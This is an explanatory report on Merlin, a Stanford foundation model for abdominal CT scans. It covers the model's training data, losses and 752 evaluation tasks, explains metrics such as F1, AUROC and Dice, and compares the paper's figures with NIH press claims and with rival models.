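# Merlin's 752 CT tasks and how it compares with specialised tools

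## What is Merlin, and how was it trained?

Merlin is an artificial intelligence model for computed tomography (CT) scans of the abdomen. It converts a whole three-dimensional scan into a list of numbers called an embedding. From that embedding, Merlin or software built on it can detect diseases, pick out the matching radiology report, draft a new report or outline organs. A team led from Stanford University built the model, and *Merlin* (Blankemeier, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of it on 752 tasks. The researchers first posted the paper in 2024 and revised it on 4 March 2026, the day *Nature* published the study. The numbers for Merlin in this report come from the second version of the posted paper.

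Louis Blankemeier and Ashwin Kumar share first authorship and worked on Merlin as Stanford graduate students. Akshay Chaudhari, a Stanford professor of radiology and biomedical data science, led the project. Their co-authors include researchers at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, the University of California, Berkeley, and hospitals in Brazil, Switzerland and Taiwan.

Much of Merlin's funding came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), mainly through its institutes for biomedical imaging, heart and lung disease, and arthritis. NIH's *Machine learning analysis of CT scans* (2026) also lists the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, a shared imaging data centre and the Promedica Foundation. NIH publicised the research but did not run the tests. According to the paper, no funder took part in the study's design, analysis or writing.

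Three of the Merlin paper's authors also have a commercial interest in this kind of model. Blankemeier, Chaudhari and Zhihong Chen founded Cognita Imaging, which makes vision-language models for radiology. In November 2025, less than four months before the *Nature* publication, Radiology Partners' *Mosaic Clinical Technologies Acquires Cognita Imaging Inc* (2025) announced the company's sale to a division of Radiology Partners, a large US radiology practice. Radiology Business' *Radiology Partners acquires healthcare AI company for $80M* reported the price as $80 million. Cognita's announced product drafts results for X-rays and head CTs, not abdominal CTs, so the Merlin paper isn't a test of that product. Outsiders can also check much of the work themselves, because the team released its code and 25,494 scans with their reports, and Stanford MIMI Group's *Merlin* page offers the trained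 model under the permissive MIT licence.

### What an abdominal CT scan contains

A CT scanner sends X-rays through the body from many angles, and a computer uses the measurements to reconstruct cross-sectional images called slices. The stacked slices form a volume made of small boxes called voxels. Each voxel holds one number for how strongly the tissue there absorbs X-rays. The number is on the Hounsfield scale, where air is about -1,000, water is 0 and most soft tissue is a little above 0.

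An abdominal CT scan can have more than 300 slices, and the scans in Merlin's training data average about 417. The slices show the liver, gallbladder, spleen, pancreas, kidneys, bowel, pelvic organs and large blood vessels, along with the bottom of the lungs and part of the spine. The radiologist has to check all of these, including organs that weren't the reason for the scan, and then write a report. The findings section describes the organ systems in detail, and a shorter impression section gives the most important points.

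Blankemeier and colleagues write that reading an abdominal CT often takes 20 minutes, which is reasonable for a slow case but a little high for an average one. Sexauer and Bestler (2022), in *Time Is Money*, used time stamps from the dictation system of a hospital in Basel and found a mean of 17.9 minutes over 22,805 abdominal CTs. The time stamps start with the dictation, so they miss any time a radiologist spends looking at the images beforehand. When two radiologists timed themselves directly, 57 abdominal scans took 15.8 minutes on average. An older study that Sexauer and Bestler cite found a median of 14.3 minutes.

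Writing seems to explain only part of the time a report takes. *Radiologist Productivity Analytics* (Udare, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) examined 3,602 abdominal and pelvic CT reports by 33 radiologists and found only a weak correlation (0.355) between a report's word count and the time it took. Years of experience hardly mattered (0.167). Radiologists worked faster inside the hospital than remotely, and faster on inpatients and emergency patients than on outpatients. Sexauer and Bestler add that difficult cases take longer because radiologists consult colleagues, search the literature or lack clinical information.

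The volume of work explains the interest in automating some of it. The US performs over 85 million CT scans a year, about a quarter of them abdominal, and the Merlin paper cites a 6% annual rise in the use of medical imaging.

### Foundation models and specialised tools

A specialised tool does one job, such as outlining organs or detecting one disease. Veye Lung Nodules, for example, helps radiologists assess small spots in the lungs. In a study of 39,323 chest CTs that Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported on, the adjusted median reporting time was 21.3 minutes without the software and 18.2 minutes with it. That is a useful saving, but the software can't detect an enlarged spleen. Developers would normally collect new scans, have experts label them and train another model from scratch to do that.

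Developers train a foundation model once on a large and varied body of data, then reuse it for many tasks with little or no further training. They hope that what it learns about livers and blood vessels will also help with tasks they did not plan for. The risk is that it will be mediocre at every task, which is why the comparison with specialised tools matters.

Merlin is also a vision-language model, meaning that it was trained on images paired with text. Hospitals routinely produce such pairs because nearly every scan gets a report, and they also record diagnosis codes for each visit. The diagnosis codes served as labels in Merlin's training, and the reports are expert descriptions of the images. The team avoided paying anyone to create new labels for the training. NIH's *Automated CT scan analysis could fast-track clinical assessments* (2026) describes foundation models as trained on "unlabeled"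 datasets, which is only loosely true of Merlin.

### The training data

The team collected consecutive abdominal CTs from Stanford patients between December 2012 and October 2018. About 37% of the patients were inpatients and 35% came through the emergency department, so the group was sicker than the general population. The mean age was 54. A CT study usually contains several series of images, and the team kept the one with the most slices. In 97% of cases, that series was taken in the portal venous phase, when injected dye has reached the veins of the liver.

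The team then split the data into sets for training, checking progress during training (validation) and final testing.

| Part | CT scans | Patients | Slices | Diagnosis codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 15,331 | 11,010 | 6,387,231 | 1,839,559 |
| Validation | 5,060 | 3,644 | 2,099,217 | 557,927 |
| Test | 5,137 | 3,667 | 2,142,061 | 597,807 |
| Total | 25,528 | 18,321 | 10,628,509 | 2,995,293 |

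The patient counts add up to the total, so no patient appears in two parts of the dataset. If patients did overlap, a model could do well on the test by recognising a body from its training scans. External validation, which uses scans from hospitals that supplied no training data, is a harder check.

NIH's press release says the training used "nearly one million" diagnosis codes, but the paper reports 1.84 million. The closest figure in the paper is 954,013, the number of codes from the older ICD-9 system across all three parts of the data.

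The team used only the findings sections of the reports for training, which came to about 6 million tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 390 per scan. They left out the impression sections, which could therefore serve later as unfamiliar text for testing.

The dataset contains 16,553 different ICD-9 and ICD-10 codes, the standard diagnosis codes that hospitals use for records and billing. Many overlap in meaning, so the team used an existing scheme, the PheWAS mapping, to group them into 1,692 phenotypes, each a family of related codes that counts as one condition. The phenotypes form a tree, and a patient with a specific condition also counts as positive for the broader ones above it. Each scan is therefore labelled with a 1 or 0 for every phenotype.

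These labels are rough because a code describes the patient during that hospital visit, and the condition may not be visible in the abdomen. Codes for past and present illnesses can also fall in the same family. Machine learning researchers call this weak supervision. A single label may give the model little information about the image, but 1.8 million of them can still provide a usable signal.

### The training, step by step

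The first step puts all scans into the same form. Software turns every volume to the same orientation and resamples it so that each voxel measures 1.5 by 1.5 mm within a slice and 3 mm from one slice to the next. It then maps Hounsfield values from -1,000 to 1,000 linearly onto a scale from 0 to 1. Soft tissue at 40, for example, becomes 0.52, and anything above 1,000 becomes 1. Finally, it crops or pads the volume to 224 x 224 x 160 voxels (about 8 million), which cover a box of 33.6 by 33.6 by 48 cm around the centre of the scan. Anything outside the box is lost.

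The volume then goes into the image encoder, the part of Merlin that produces the embedding. The encoder is a ResNet-152, a neural network with 152 layers. Each layer slides small grids of weights over its input to detect local patterns, which are simple in the early layers, such as edges, and more complex in later ones. ResNets were designed for flat photographs, so the team "inflated" one. They took weights from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photos, and copied them along the third dimension, turning each flat grid into a small block. Merlin's training therefore began with a network that could already detect edges and textures. The encoder finally reduces the scan to a grid of 7 x 7 x 10 positions with 2,048 numbers at each.

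A second network, the text encoder, does the same for reports. The team chose Clinical Longformer, a language model for medical text, because it can take in 4,096 tokens at a time and 21% of the findings sections exceed 512 tokens. OpenCLIP and BioMedCLIP, two older vision-language models that the team used for comparison, can take in only 77 and 256 tokens, respectively. Both of Merlin's encoders produce embeddings of 512 numbers for comparing scans with reports.

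Training adjusts the weights of both networks, step by step, to reduce a loss, which is a number that is high when the output is wrong. Merlin's training uses two losses together.

The first loss is binary cross-entropy, which covers the diagnosis codes. For each of the 1,692 phenotypes, Merlin outputs a probability p that the patient has it. The loss is -log(p) if the patient does and -log(1 - p) if not. For a patient with kidney stones, a prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a prediction of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30, so a confident mistake produces a much larger loss than a correct but slightly less certain prediction.

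The second loss is contrastive and goes by the name InfoNCE. It pulls each scan towards its own report and pushes it away from the reports of other patients. "Towards" here refers to cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction: 1 if they do, 0 if they are unrelated and -1 if they are opposite. For a batch of N scans with their N reports, the standard formula for scan i is:

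L(i) = -log [ exp(s(i,i) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i,j) / τ) ]

Here s(i,j) is the cosine similarity between scan i and report j, the sum runs over all N reports in the batch, and τ (the "temperature") controls how sharply the formula separates close matches from distant ones. The formula penalises the model when the similarity between a scan and its own report is a small share of the total over all reports in the batch. CLIP, the 2021 OpenAI model that made this method popular, also compares in the other direction, from each text to all the images, and averages the two results.

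In a batch of three with τ = 0.5, if a scan has a similarity of 0.8 to its own report and 0.2 and 0.1 to the others, the correct report gets a share of 0.65 and the loss is 0.44. If the scan instead has a similarity of 0.2 to its own report and 0.8 and 0.1 to the others, the share drops to 0.19 and the loss rises to 1.64. Merlin's batches held 18 scans, the most that would fit into the memory of the graphics processor (GPU), so each scan was compared with its own report and 17 wrong ones. Earlier work suggests that contrastive training benefits from much larger batches, and the authors list batch size as something to improve.

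If Merlin trained only on whole reports, it could learn to match a scan to its report from one or two striking phrases and ignore the rest. Users' prompts would also be much shorter than the training texts. The team therefore alternated between training steps that used the full findings sections and steps that used only the part about one region, such as the gallbladder or the pancreas. Each of these single-region steps used the same region for the whole batch, and the training rotated through 12 regions. When the software couldn't find the right passage in a report, it used the full text.

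One drawback is that several of the 18 snippets in a gallbladder batch may describe the gallbladder as normal, yet the loss counts all but one of them as wrong for any given scan. Even so, the splitting mattered a great deal for some tasks.

Training took about 160 hours, just under a week, on a single Nvidia A6000 GPU with 48 GB of memory. It made 100 passes through 15,331 scans in batches of 18, or roughly 85,000 steps of almost seven seconds each. The authors emphasise these modest computing needs because many hospitals have their own scans and reports but no large computing cluster.

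### Three ways of using the trained model

Zero-shot use needs no labelled examples of the task. To check a scan for ascites (fluid in the abdominal cavity), a user writes some phrases that describe it as present, such as "large volume ascites present", and others that describe it as absent, such as "no ascites". Merlin embeds the scan and all the phrases, then classifies the scan as showing ascites if it is on average more similar to the first group. This works because contrastive training has put scans and text into the same space.

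A linear probe needs labelled examples but leaves Merlin unchanged. Researchers run the scans through the image encoder, save the embeddings and train a simple classifier that multiplies each number in an embedding by a weight and adds up the results. Each embedding has 2,048 numbers, so a probe for one finding has about 2,000 weights. Because the classifier is so simple, its score mostly reflects how much useful information the embedding already contains. This makes probes a convenient way to compare foundation models.

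Fine-tuning goes further and continues to train the model's own weights on the new task, as the team did to predict chronic diseases up to five years ahead. This usually lets the model adapt more, but the result is in effect a new model for that task. If a fine-tuned Merlin beats a specialised tool, that shows the broad training was a good starting point, but not that one unchanged model can do everything.

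Merlin predicts diagnosis codes without any further training, but its original training included such codes as labels, so this task does not fit neatly into any of these three descriptions.

### How to read the scores

F1 combines precision, the share of flagged scans that have the condition, and recall, the share of scans with the condition that the model flags. Suppose 10 scans show fluid around a lung, and a model flags 12 scans, 8 of them correctly. Precision is 8/12 = 0.67 and recall is 8/10 = 0.80. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 x 0.67 x 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) = 0.73. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower value, so a model can't make up for very low recall with perfect precision.

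How good an F1 score is depends on how common the finding is in the test. The team's zero-shot test used equal numbers of positive and negative scans for each finding, so random guessing scores 0.5 and always answering yes scores 0.67, with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random scan with the condition gets a higher score than a random scan without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a model gives two patients with diabetes scores of 0.9 and 0.3, and three patients without it scores of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a patient who has diabetes with one who doesn't. The 0.9 is higher than all three scores from patients without diabetes and the 0.3 is higher than one, so the AUROC is 4/6, or about 0.67.

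AUROC and accuracy are different measures, but NIH's summary of 17 March 2026 reports Merlin's average AUROC of 0.81 for diagnosis codes as "81% accuracy". On average, a phenotype in that test applies to about 3% of scans, so a program that always answered no would be right about 97% of the time but have an AUROC of only 0.5.

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is stricter about rare conditions because it accounts for how many false alarms come with each true case. One common way to calculate it is to go down the ranking, note the precision at each true case, and average those values. In the diabetes example, the first true case is at the top (precision 1/1) and the second is fourth (2/4), for an average of 0.75. Guessing would score about 0.4, since two of the five patients have the disease. For a condition that affects 3% of patients, guessing scores about 0.03, so even an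 AUPRC of 0.14 is more than four times the chance score.

The Dice score measures how closely two outlines overlap. It is twice the number of voxels they share, divided by the sum of their sizes. If a model marks 100 voxels as spleen, the reference outline has 80, and they share 72, the score is 2 x 72 / (100 + 80) = 0.80. A perfect match scores 1, and outlines that share no voxels score 0.

Recall@1 measures how often a model ranks the correct report first when matching a scan against a pool of candidate reports. If it does so for three out of four scans, Recall@1 is 0.75. The task gets much harder as the pool grows, because guessing succeeds one time in 4 with a pool of 4 but only one time in 64 with the pools of 64 that the Merlin team used for its main results.

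Most of Merlin's scores come with a 95% confidence interval. The team usually drew 1,000 samples from the test scans, allowing repeats, and measured how much the score varied between samples. The interval therefore reflects chance in the choice of test scans but not in the training, because every sample is scored with the same trained model.

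## What are the 752 tasks?

The number 752 is the sum of six types of task:

| Type of task | Number of tasks | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting findings from written prompts | 31 | 4.1% |
| Predicting phenotypes (groups of related diagnosis codes) | 692 | 92.0% |
| Matching scans to reports | 2 | 0.3% |
| Predicting chronic diseases up to five years ahead | 6 | 0.8% |
| Writing reports | 1 | 0.1% |
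| Outlining organs | 20 | 2.7% |
| Total | 752 | 100% |

Of the 752 tasks, 692 are phenotypes. Merlin outputs probabilities for all 1,692 phenotypes at once, and Blankemeier and colleagues scored these 692. Most of the "more than 750 individual tasks" in NIH's press release are therefore outputs of one classifier.

The team scored only phenotypes with more than 20 positive scans in the test set. That left out 1,000 rarer ones, whose scores would have depended on very few patients. The remaining 692 overlap because they include both broad and specific conditions. Some aren't visible on a scan. For example, the most common group of phenotypes in the test set is abdominal pain, at 68%, and a CT scan can show a possible cause of pain but not the pain itself.

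The rest of the count depends on what the team chose to call a task. Organ outlining counts as 20 tasks because there are 20 structures, although one network outlines them all. Report writing counts as one, although the team scored 13 sections of the report separately. Matching scans to reports counts as two, one for the findings section and one for the impression section. The team also ran both matching tests in reverse, starting from the text and looking for the scan, but didn't count those as additional tasks. Merlin performs 725 of the 752 tasks with only its original training, and three adapted versions perform the other 27.

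The 752 tasks leave out one large test, in which the team trained linear probes to detect 24 conditions on chest CTs. Including those would bring the total to 776. The version of the paper that Blankemeier and colleagues posted in June 2024 already had the same 752 tasks, but its only outside scans were 7,000 from a single hospital. The revision added two more hospitals, the chest scans and many comparisons with other models, but kept the list of 752 tasks the same.

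Blankemeier and colleagues describe the tasks as diagnostic, prognostic and "quality-related", and NIH lists "quality assessment" among them, but none of the tasks involves rating the quality of a scan. Blankemeier and colleagues don't explain "quality-related". It may refer to diagnosis codes, since they suggest that Merlin could help hospitals avoid billing errors.

### How each test works

| Type of task | Input | Output | Source of the correct answers | Test scans | Metric | Further training |
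|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | A scan, plus phrases that describe the finding as present or absent | Present or absent | Radiology reports; for fractures, grades supplied with the VerSe dataset | Drawn from 5,137 at Stanford and 37,855 at other hospitals, plus VerSe | F1 | None |
| Phenotypes | A scan | A probability for each phenotype | Diagnosis codes from the same hospital visit | 5,137 | AUROC, AUPRC | None, but the original training used the same kind of labels |
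| Matching | A scan and a pool of report sections | A ranking of the sections | The scan's own report | 5,137 at Stanford and 7,000 elsewhere | Recall@1 | None |
| Future disease | A scan of a patient who doesn't have the disease yet | A risk score for each of six diseases | Diagnosis codes from the next five years | 20% of the eligible scans; number not stated | AUROC | Fine-tuning |
| Report writing | A scan and the name of a body region | The report section on that region | The radiologist's report | Not stated | Four measures of similarity between texts | An added adapter and part of a language model |
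| Organ outlining | A scan | Outlines of 20 structures | Outlines supplied with the TotalSegmentator dataset | 34 | Dice | An added decoder, trained together with Merlin's encoder |

#### Findings

Three radiologists helped choose 30 findings that vary in size and difficulty. The findings include fluid around a lung, an enlarged spleen, appendicitis and a surgically removed gallbladder. For each finding, the team wrote phrases that describe it as present or absent. They searched the radiology reports for these phrases to find positive and negative examples, then gave Merlin the same phrases as prompts. The team checked the resulting labels by hand, so the labels should be fairly accurate. But scans with vaguely worded reports are less likely to enter the test, because this method favours reports whose wording is close to the prompts.

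Many reports don't mention a given finding. *Clinical Reports Are Not Image Captions* (2026), one of several later papers that use the labels the Merlin team released, describes those labels as present, absent or unmentioned. Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *NV-Reason-CT*, explain that Merlin's own test excludes the unmentioned cases and balances positive and negative scans separately for each finding. Each finding therefore has its own set of test scans.

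These sets can be much smaller than 5,137 scans. Most findings have far fewer positive than negative cases (*Anatomy Contextualized Adaptation of CT Foundation Models*, 2026), so balancing throws away most of the negatives. For example, a finding with 40 positive and 2,000 negative scans would be tested on only 80 scans. Balancing makes the scores of different findings easier to compare, but it doesn't reproduce the mix of patients in a hospital. In *Organ-Aware Attention Improves CT Triage and Classification*, Dahal, Bhandari and colleagues (2026) instead tested the 30 findings on the full public test set, which has 5,082 scans in their version.

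The 31st finding appears to be a fractured vertebra. The Merlin paper never lists 31 findings, but it describes one other test of the same kind, on VerSe, a public collection of spine CTs with a fracture grade for each vertebra. The team cropped scans with fractures around likely fracture sites and scans without fractures around the centre. The two groups therefore differ in framing as well as in fractures, which could make them easier to tell apart.

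#### Phenotypes

The authors call phenotype prediction a "non-adapted" task, but Merlin's original training used the same kind of labels, so this is ordinary supervised classification on new patients. It isn't zero-shot, a term the authors reserve for findings and matching.

The two types of task overlap. Pleural effusion (fluid around a lung) and splenomegaly (an enlarged spleen) each appear as both a finding and a phenotype, so the count includes some conditions twice. Merlin had already trained on diagnosis codes for some of the findings that it later detected "zero-shot". Even when the condition is the same, a finding is positive if the radiologist described it in the report, while a phenotype is positive if the hospital recorded a matching code during the visit.

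#### Matching scans to reports

Matching needs no labels because every scan already has a report. The team divided the 5,137 test scans into separate pools of 64, which made 80 full pools.

The authors worried that Merlin might have learned a shortcut for pairing the long findings sections with scans. They therefore repeated the test in a harder form, using the impression sections, which are shorter and were not part of Merlin's training.

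#### Future disease

The six diseases are chronic kidney disease, diabetes, high blood pressure, osteoporosis, ischaemic heart disease and atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease. For each disease, the team used diagnosis codes to sort patients into four groups:

- patients who stayed free of the disease for at least five years after the scan
- patients who received the diagnosis within five years
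- patients who already had the diagnosis at the time of the scan
- patients whose records ended too early to tell

The test uses only the first two groups. All of these scans were new to Merlin, and the team split them again into 60% for fine-tuning, 20% for validation and 20% for testing.

The fine-tuning datasets are small. The one for kidney disease had 90 scans from patients who later developed it and 513 from patients who didn't. Across the six diseases, the number of positive examples ranged from 68 to 136. If the split was even, the test sets had about a third as many, or roughly 23 to 45 per disease. A diagnosis code records when a doctor identified the disease, which can be years after it began, so some of these "future" cases may have been present but undiagnosed on the day of the scan.

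#### Report writing

Merlin can't write text by itself, so the team connected it to RadLlama-7B, a language model already trained on radiology reports and clinical notes. A small adapter converts image features into a form the language model can use. The team then trained the adapter and about 5% of the language model's weights. The system writes one section at a time, prompted with the name of an organ system.

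Software compared each section with the radiologist's version using four metrics. Two mostly reflect shared wording, one compares overall meaning, and one measures whether the same findings appear with the same details, such as location and severity. The team also annotated sample reports phrase by phrase to show which statements were right or wrong.

#### Organ outlining

This task requires Merlin to produce an exact three-dimensional outline of each structure, not just name it. NIH's press release calls this "identifying anatomical features", a phrase repeated in Healthcare Purchasing News' *NIH-Funded Researchers Develop AI Model to Assess CT Scans* (2026). Yee's *AI model shows promise for reading CT scans like a radiologist would* describes it more precisely as organ segmentation across 20 structures. "Organ" is a loose term here, since eight of the 20 are bones: six lower-back vertebrae,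 the sacrum, and the sacrum's top segment, which is counted separately. The other 12 include the liver, the pancreas and each kidney.

NIH's release gives anatomical features as an example of a simple task, but it also quotes Kumar, who puts outlining organs among the "more complicated tasks" that called for additional training. Kumar's description fits the paper better, because the team had to add a decoder, a second network that turns Merlin's compressed features back into a full-size image, and train it on 293 scans with finished outlines. They tested it on 34 scans from the same public dataset, the smallest test with a stated size.

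### Which tasks were tested outside Stanford?

The paper's 44,098 scans from other hospitals cover only 32 of the 752 tasks, or about 4%. The team tested the 30 abdominal findings at three outside hospitals and the two matching tasks at one of them. Another 21 tasks (the fracture test and the 20 organs) use public datasets.

The remaining 699 tasks, or 93%, have results only from Stanford. They are the phenotypes, the six future diseases and report writing. The patients in these tests were new to Merlin, but the scanners, the reporting style and the hospital's coding habits were not. Coding habits matter most for the phenotypes, because another hospital may assign different codes to similar patients.

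Yee quotes the authors as saying that Merlin had "consistent and strong performance" on over 44,000 external scans. That statement covers the 30 findings and the chest conditions, and the chest conditions aren't among the 752 tasks. It doesn't cover diagnosis codes or future disease, which NIH's announcements emphasize.

The correct answers at the outside hospitals also came from a somewhat different process. At two of them, software searched the reports for the same phrases as at Stanford. At the third, the language model Qwen3-30B derived the answers from the reports.

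### Discrepancies in the counts

Several numbers differ between parts of the paper. The differences are too small to affect the results, but they can confuse anyone comparing accounts of the study.

| Quantity | Figures given | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 30 or 31 | 31 includes vertebral fracture |
| Phenotypes scored | 691 or 692 | 692 fits the paper's quarters of 173 phenotypes each |
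| Scans from the first outside hospital | 6,997 or 7,000 | 7,000 is probably rounded |
| Scans from the second outside hospital | 25,986 or 25,997 | 25,986 fits the total |
| Abdominal scans from all outside hospitals | 37,855 or 37,885 | The three hospitals add up to 37,855 |
| Fewest positive examples for a future disease | 68 or 69 | Unclear |

The public version of the dataset is also slightly smaller than the one in the Merlin paper, with 25,494 scans instead of 25,528. *Clinical Reports Are Not Image Captions* counts 15,309 scans for training and 5,125 for testing. The Merlin paper has 22 more for training and 12 more for testing, which accounts for all 34 missing scans. Later studies that use the public test set therefore don't use exactly the same scans as the original.

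The paper and NIH's account of it differ more on the number of test scans. In its press release, NIH says Merlin was tested on "more than 50,000 previously unseen abdominal CT scans" from four hospitals. The paper reports 5,137 test scans from Stanford and 44,098 from the other three hospitals, or 49,235 in total. Of these, 6,243 show the chest, which leaves 42,992 abdominal scans. NIH's summary of 17 March also gives the figure of 50,000, but includes public datasets in it. The organ test adds only 34 scans, so reaching 50,000 would take almost 7,000 more from VerSe, but VerSe is much smaller than that.

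## How well does Merlin detect findings it is asked about in words?

Given only a written description, Merlin detects some findings very well, such as fluid around a lung, and others poorly, such as kidney cysts. Its average F1 score over 30 findings on Stanford scans was 0.741, compared with 0.632 for the best rival that the team retrained on the same data. Answering "yes" every time would probably score 0.667 on this test, which is higher than the rival's score and 0.074 below Merlin's.

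### From written phrases to an answer

Merlin checks a scan for ascites by comparing it, using cosine similarity, with phrases that describe ascites as present or absent. In the example below, "large volume ascites present" and "no ascites" come from Blankemeier and colleagues. The other phrases and all the numbers are invented.

| Phrase | Group | Similarity to the scan |
|---|---|---|
| large volume ascites present | Present | 0.34 |
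| moderate ascites | Present | 0.30 |
| free fluid around the liver | Present | 0.23 |
| no ascites | Absent | 0.27 |
| no free fluid in the abdomen | Absent | 0.21 |

The "present" phrases average 0.29 and the "absent" phrases average 0.24, so the answer is yes. In symbols, with v for the scan, p for the m phrases that describe the finding as present and a for the n phrases that describe it as absent, Merlin answers yes if:

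(1/m) Σᵢ cos(v, pᵢ) > (1/n) Σⱼ cos(v, aⱼ)

Averaging makes the answer depend less on any single wording. In the example, "no ascites" is closer to the scan than "free fluid around the liver" is, but the averages still give the right result.

The rule is also a linear classifier. If every embedding is scaled to length 1, subtracting the average embedding of the "absent" phrases from that of the "present" phrases gives 512 weights. Multiplying the scan's numbers by these weights and summing gives a positive total for yes and a negative one for no. A linear probe works the same way, but it learns its weights from labelled scans instead of getting them from the text encoder.

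This rule has no adjustable cut-off. If the "absent" phrases for a finding lie closer to nearly every scan than the "present" phrases do, Merlin will nearly always answer no, even if it ranks the scans correctly. This is a real risk because text encoders tend to place a finding close to its negation. *Clinical Reports Are Not Image Captions* measured this for 43 findings with a general text encoder that had no training on CT reports. The median similarity between "X" and "no X" was 0.84, compared with 0.55 between two different findings. Training a smaller encoder on report sentences reduced the similarity between "X" and "no X" from 0.90 to 0.79, but "no X" was still the nearest phrase to "X" for almost every finding. Merlin uses a different text encoder, so its similarities may be higher or lower.

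Merlin's performance also depends on the exact wording of the prompts. When Myronenko and colleagues ran it on chest CTs, it had an AUROC of 0.66 with the prompts "X is present" and "No X", but 0.59 when they replaced "No X" with "X is not present".

Merlin's training reports describe all 30 findings, some very often, so "zero-shot" here means only that Merlin was given no table of labels for them. In the public version of the training set, 2,665 scans are positive for atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) and 71 for an aneurysm of the abdominal aorta. To test how much such exposure helps, *Clinical Reports Are Not Image Captions* removed every mention of the tested findings from the training text of its own chest model, STAT. The model's AUROC fell by almost 10 points on a scale of 100, both on familiar data and at an outside hospital.

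### The scans behind each finding

Because the team tested each finding on equal numbers of positive and negative scans, some findings were tested on far fewer scans than others. *Anatomy Contextualized Adaptation of CT Foundation Models* counts the labels in the public test set, which should be close to the team's own. Aortic aneurysm has 17 positive scans, so a balanced test would have only 34 scans. Atelectasis has 903 positives and 990 negatives, enough for a balanced test of 1,806. Seven of the 30 findings would have fewer than 100 scans. The average F1 gives all 30 findings equal weight, so a few aneurysm scans can move it as much as hundreds of atelectasis scans.

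For six findings, positive scans outnumber negative ones because radiologists seldom write that these findings are absent. Fatty liver has 272 positive scans and only 27 whose reports rule it out, and atherosclerosis has 879 and 55. Balancing the positives and negatives discards most of the positive scans for these findings.

### Merlin and its rivals at Stanford

Blankemeier and colleagues compared Merlin with three vision-language models designed for 2D images. OpenCLIP was trained on general web images and BioMedCLIP on biomedical images. They built the third, ResnetCLIP, from the same text encoder as Merlin and a 2D version of Merlin's image network.

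| Model | How it reads a scan | Trained on Merlin's data? | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | Slice by slice | No | 0.276 |
| BioMedCLIP | Slice by slice | No | 0.285 |
| OpenCLIP | Slice by slice | Yes | 0.272 |
| ResnetCLIP | Slice by slice | Yes | 0.293 |
| BioMedCLIP | Slice by slice | Yes | 0.432 |
| BioMedCLIP | Slices merged into one embedding | Yes | 0.587 |
| ResnetCLIP | Slices merged into one embedding | Yes | 0.614 |
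| OpenCLIP | Slices merged into one embedding | Yes | 0.632 |
| Merlin | Whole volume at once | Yes | 0.741 |

The slice-by-slice models compare each slice with the phrases and average the results, so a gallstone visible in five of 160 slices hardly changes the average. Using only the best-matching slice raised the scores of the two unadapted models by about 30%, to roughly 0.36 and 0.38.

Of the slice-by-slice models, only BioMedCLIP improved much with retraining. Each training step paired one random slice with text from the report, and the slice must often have lacked what the text described. Merging the slices helped far more. The merged versions use a small trained layer to compress 160 slice embeddings into one, which the software compares with the phrases as it does for Merlin.

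Merlin's 95% confidence interval is 0.727 to 0.755, well above the best rival's 0.613 to 0.647, so chance in the choice of test scans can't explain the gap. Part of the gap might come from unequal training. The merged models made only 10 passes through the training scans in this form, in batches of 2 to 16. Merlin trained in batches of 18, with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) set to shrink to zero over 300 passes.

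### What always saying yes would score

On a balanced test, a program that labels every scan positive scores 0.667 if F1 is calculated for the positive scans alone. Some software also calculates an F1 for the negative scans and averages the two. The program never identifies a negative scan, so its second F1 is 0 and the average is 0.333. Random guessing scores 0.5 under both definitions.

Merlin's scores probably use the first definition, positive-class F1. Myronenko and colleagues describe the original test that way, and the scores of the unadapted models, OpenCLIP and BioMedCLIP, fit that description. Both averaged less than 0.29. Under the two-class definition, a model with no skill would score between 0.333 and 0.5 on a balanced test, whatever share of scans it flags, so both models would have to be worse than guessing.

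Under the positive-class definition, a model with no skill that labels a share r of the scans positive has an expected F1 of about 2r / (2r + 1). Labelling 19% of scans positive gives 0.276, OpenCLIP's score. The low scores may therefore mostly reflect how rarely these models label a scan positive, and they don't show that the models are worse than guessing. The large gap to Merlin is also partly due to how rarely they do so.

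The best retrained rival, with an F1 of 0.632, also scores below always answering yes, as does Merlin itself at the first outside hospital (0.647). Both may still be useful. A model that catches half of the cases and raises false alarms on 10% of the other scans has an F1 of only 0.625, but it is right about 70% of the scans, compared with 50% for always answering yes.

For a single finding, an F1 of 0.741 on balanced scans could mean anywhere from 65% correct answers, if Merlin catches every case but raises many false alarms, to 79%, if it raises no false alarms but misses many cases. If the two kinds of error are equally common, Merlin is right about 74% of both the positive and the negative scans. This is clearly better than chance, but the same error rate would produce many false alarms in a hospital, where most findings are uncommon. The table below applies these error rates to different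 mixes of patients.

| Share of scans with the finding | Share of alarms that are right | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74% | 0.74 |
| 21% | 44% | 0.55 |
| 5% | 13% | 0.22 |

The bottom row is closest to ordinary use. If a finding counts as absent whenever the report doesn't mention it, the average finding is present in about 5% of the public test scans.

### Easy and hard findings

The best evidence on individual findings comes from *Anatomy Contextualized Adaptation of CT Foundation Models*, which tested the unchanged Merlin on the public Stanford test set. It used its own phrases and kept all the labelled scans without balancing them. To get an AUROC, it ranked the scans by how much closer they were to the "present" phrases than to the "absent" ones. These were the six highest and six lowest results:

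| Finding | Merlin's AUROC | Positive scans | Negative scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgically removed gallbladder | 0.97 | 843 | 2,186 |
| Atherosclerosis | 0.96 | 879 | 55 |
| Fluid around a lung | 0.93 | 834 | 556 |
| Anasarca (swelling of the whole body) | 0.93 | 352 | 1,992 |
| Ascites | 0.90 | 365 | 183 |
| Enlarged spleen | 0.90 | 141 | 3,225 |
| Enlarged prostate | 0.68 | 81 | 1,213 |
| Atelectasis | 0.68 | 903 | 990 |
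| Fatty liver | 0.67 | 272 | 27 |
| Hiatal hernia (part of the stomach above the diaphragm) | 0.63 | 312 | 1,847 |
| Thrombosis (a blood clot in a vessel) | 0.63 | 77 | 32 |
| Kidney cyst | 0.62 | 546 | 1,412 |

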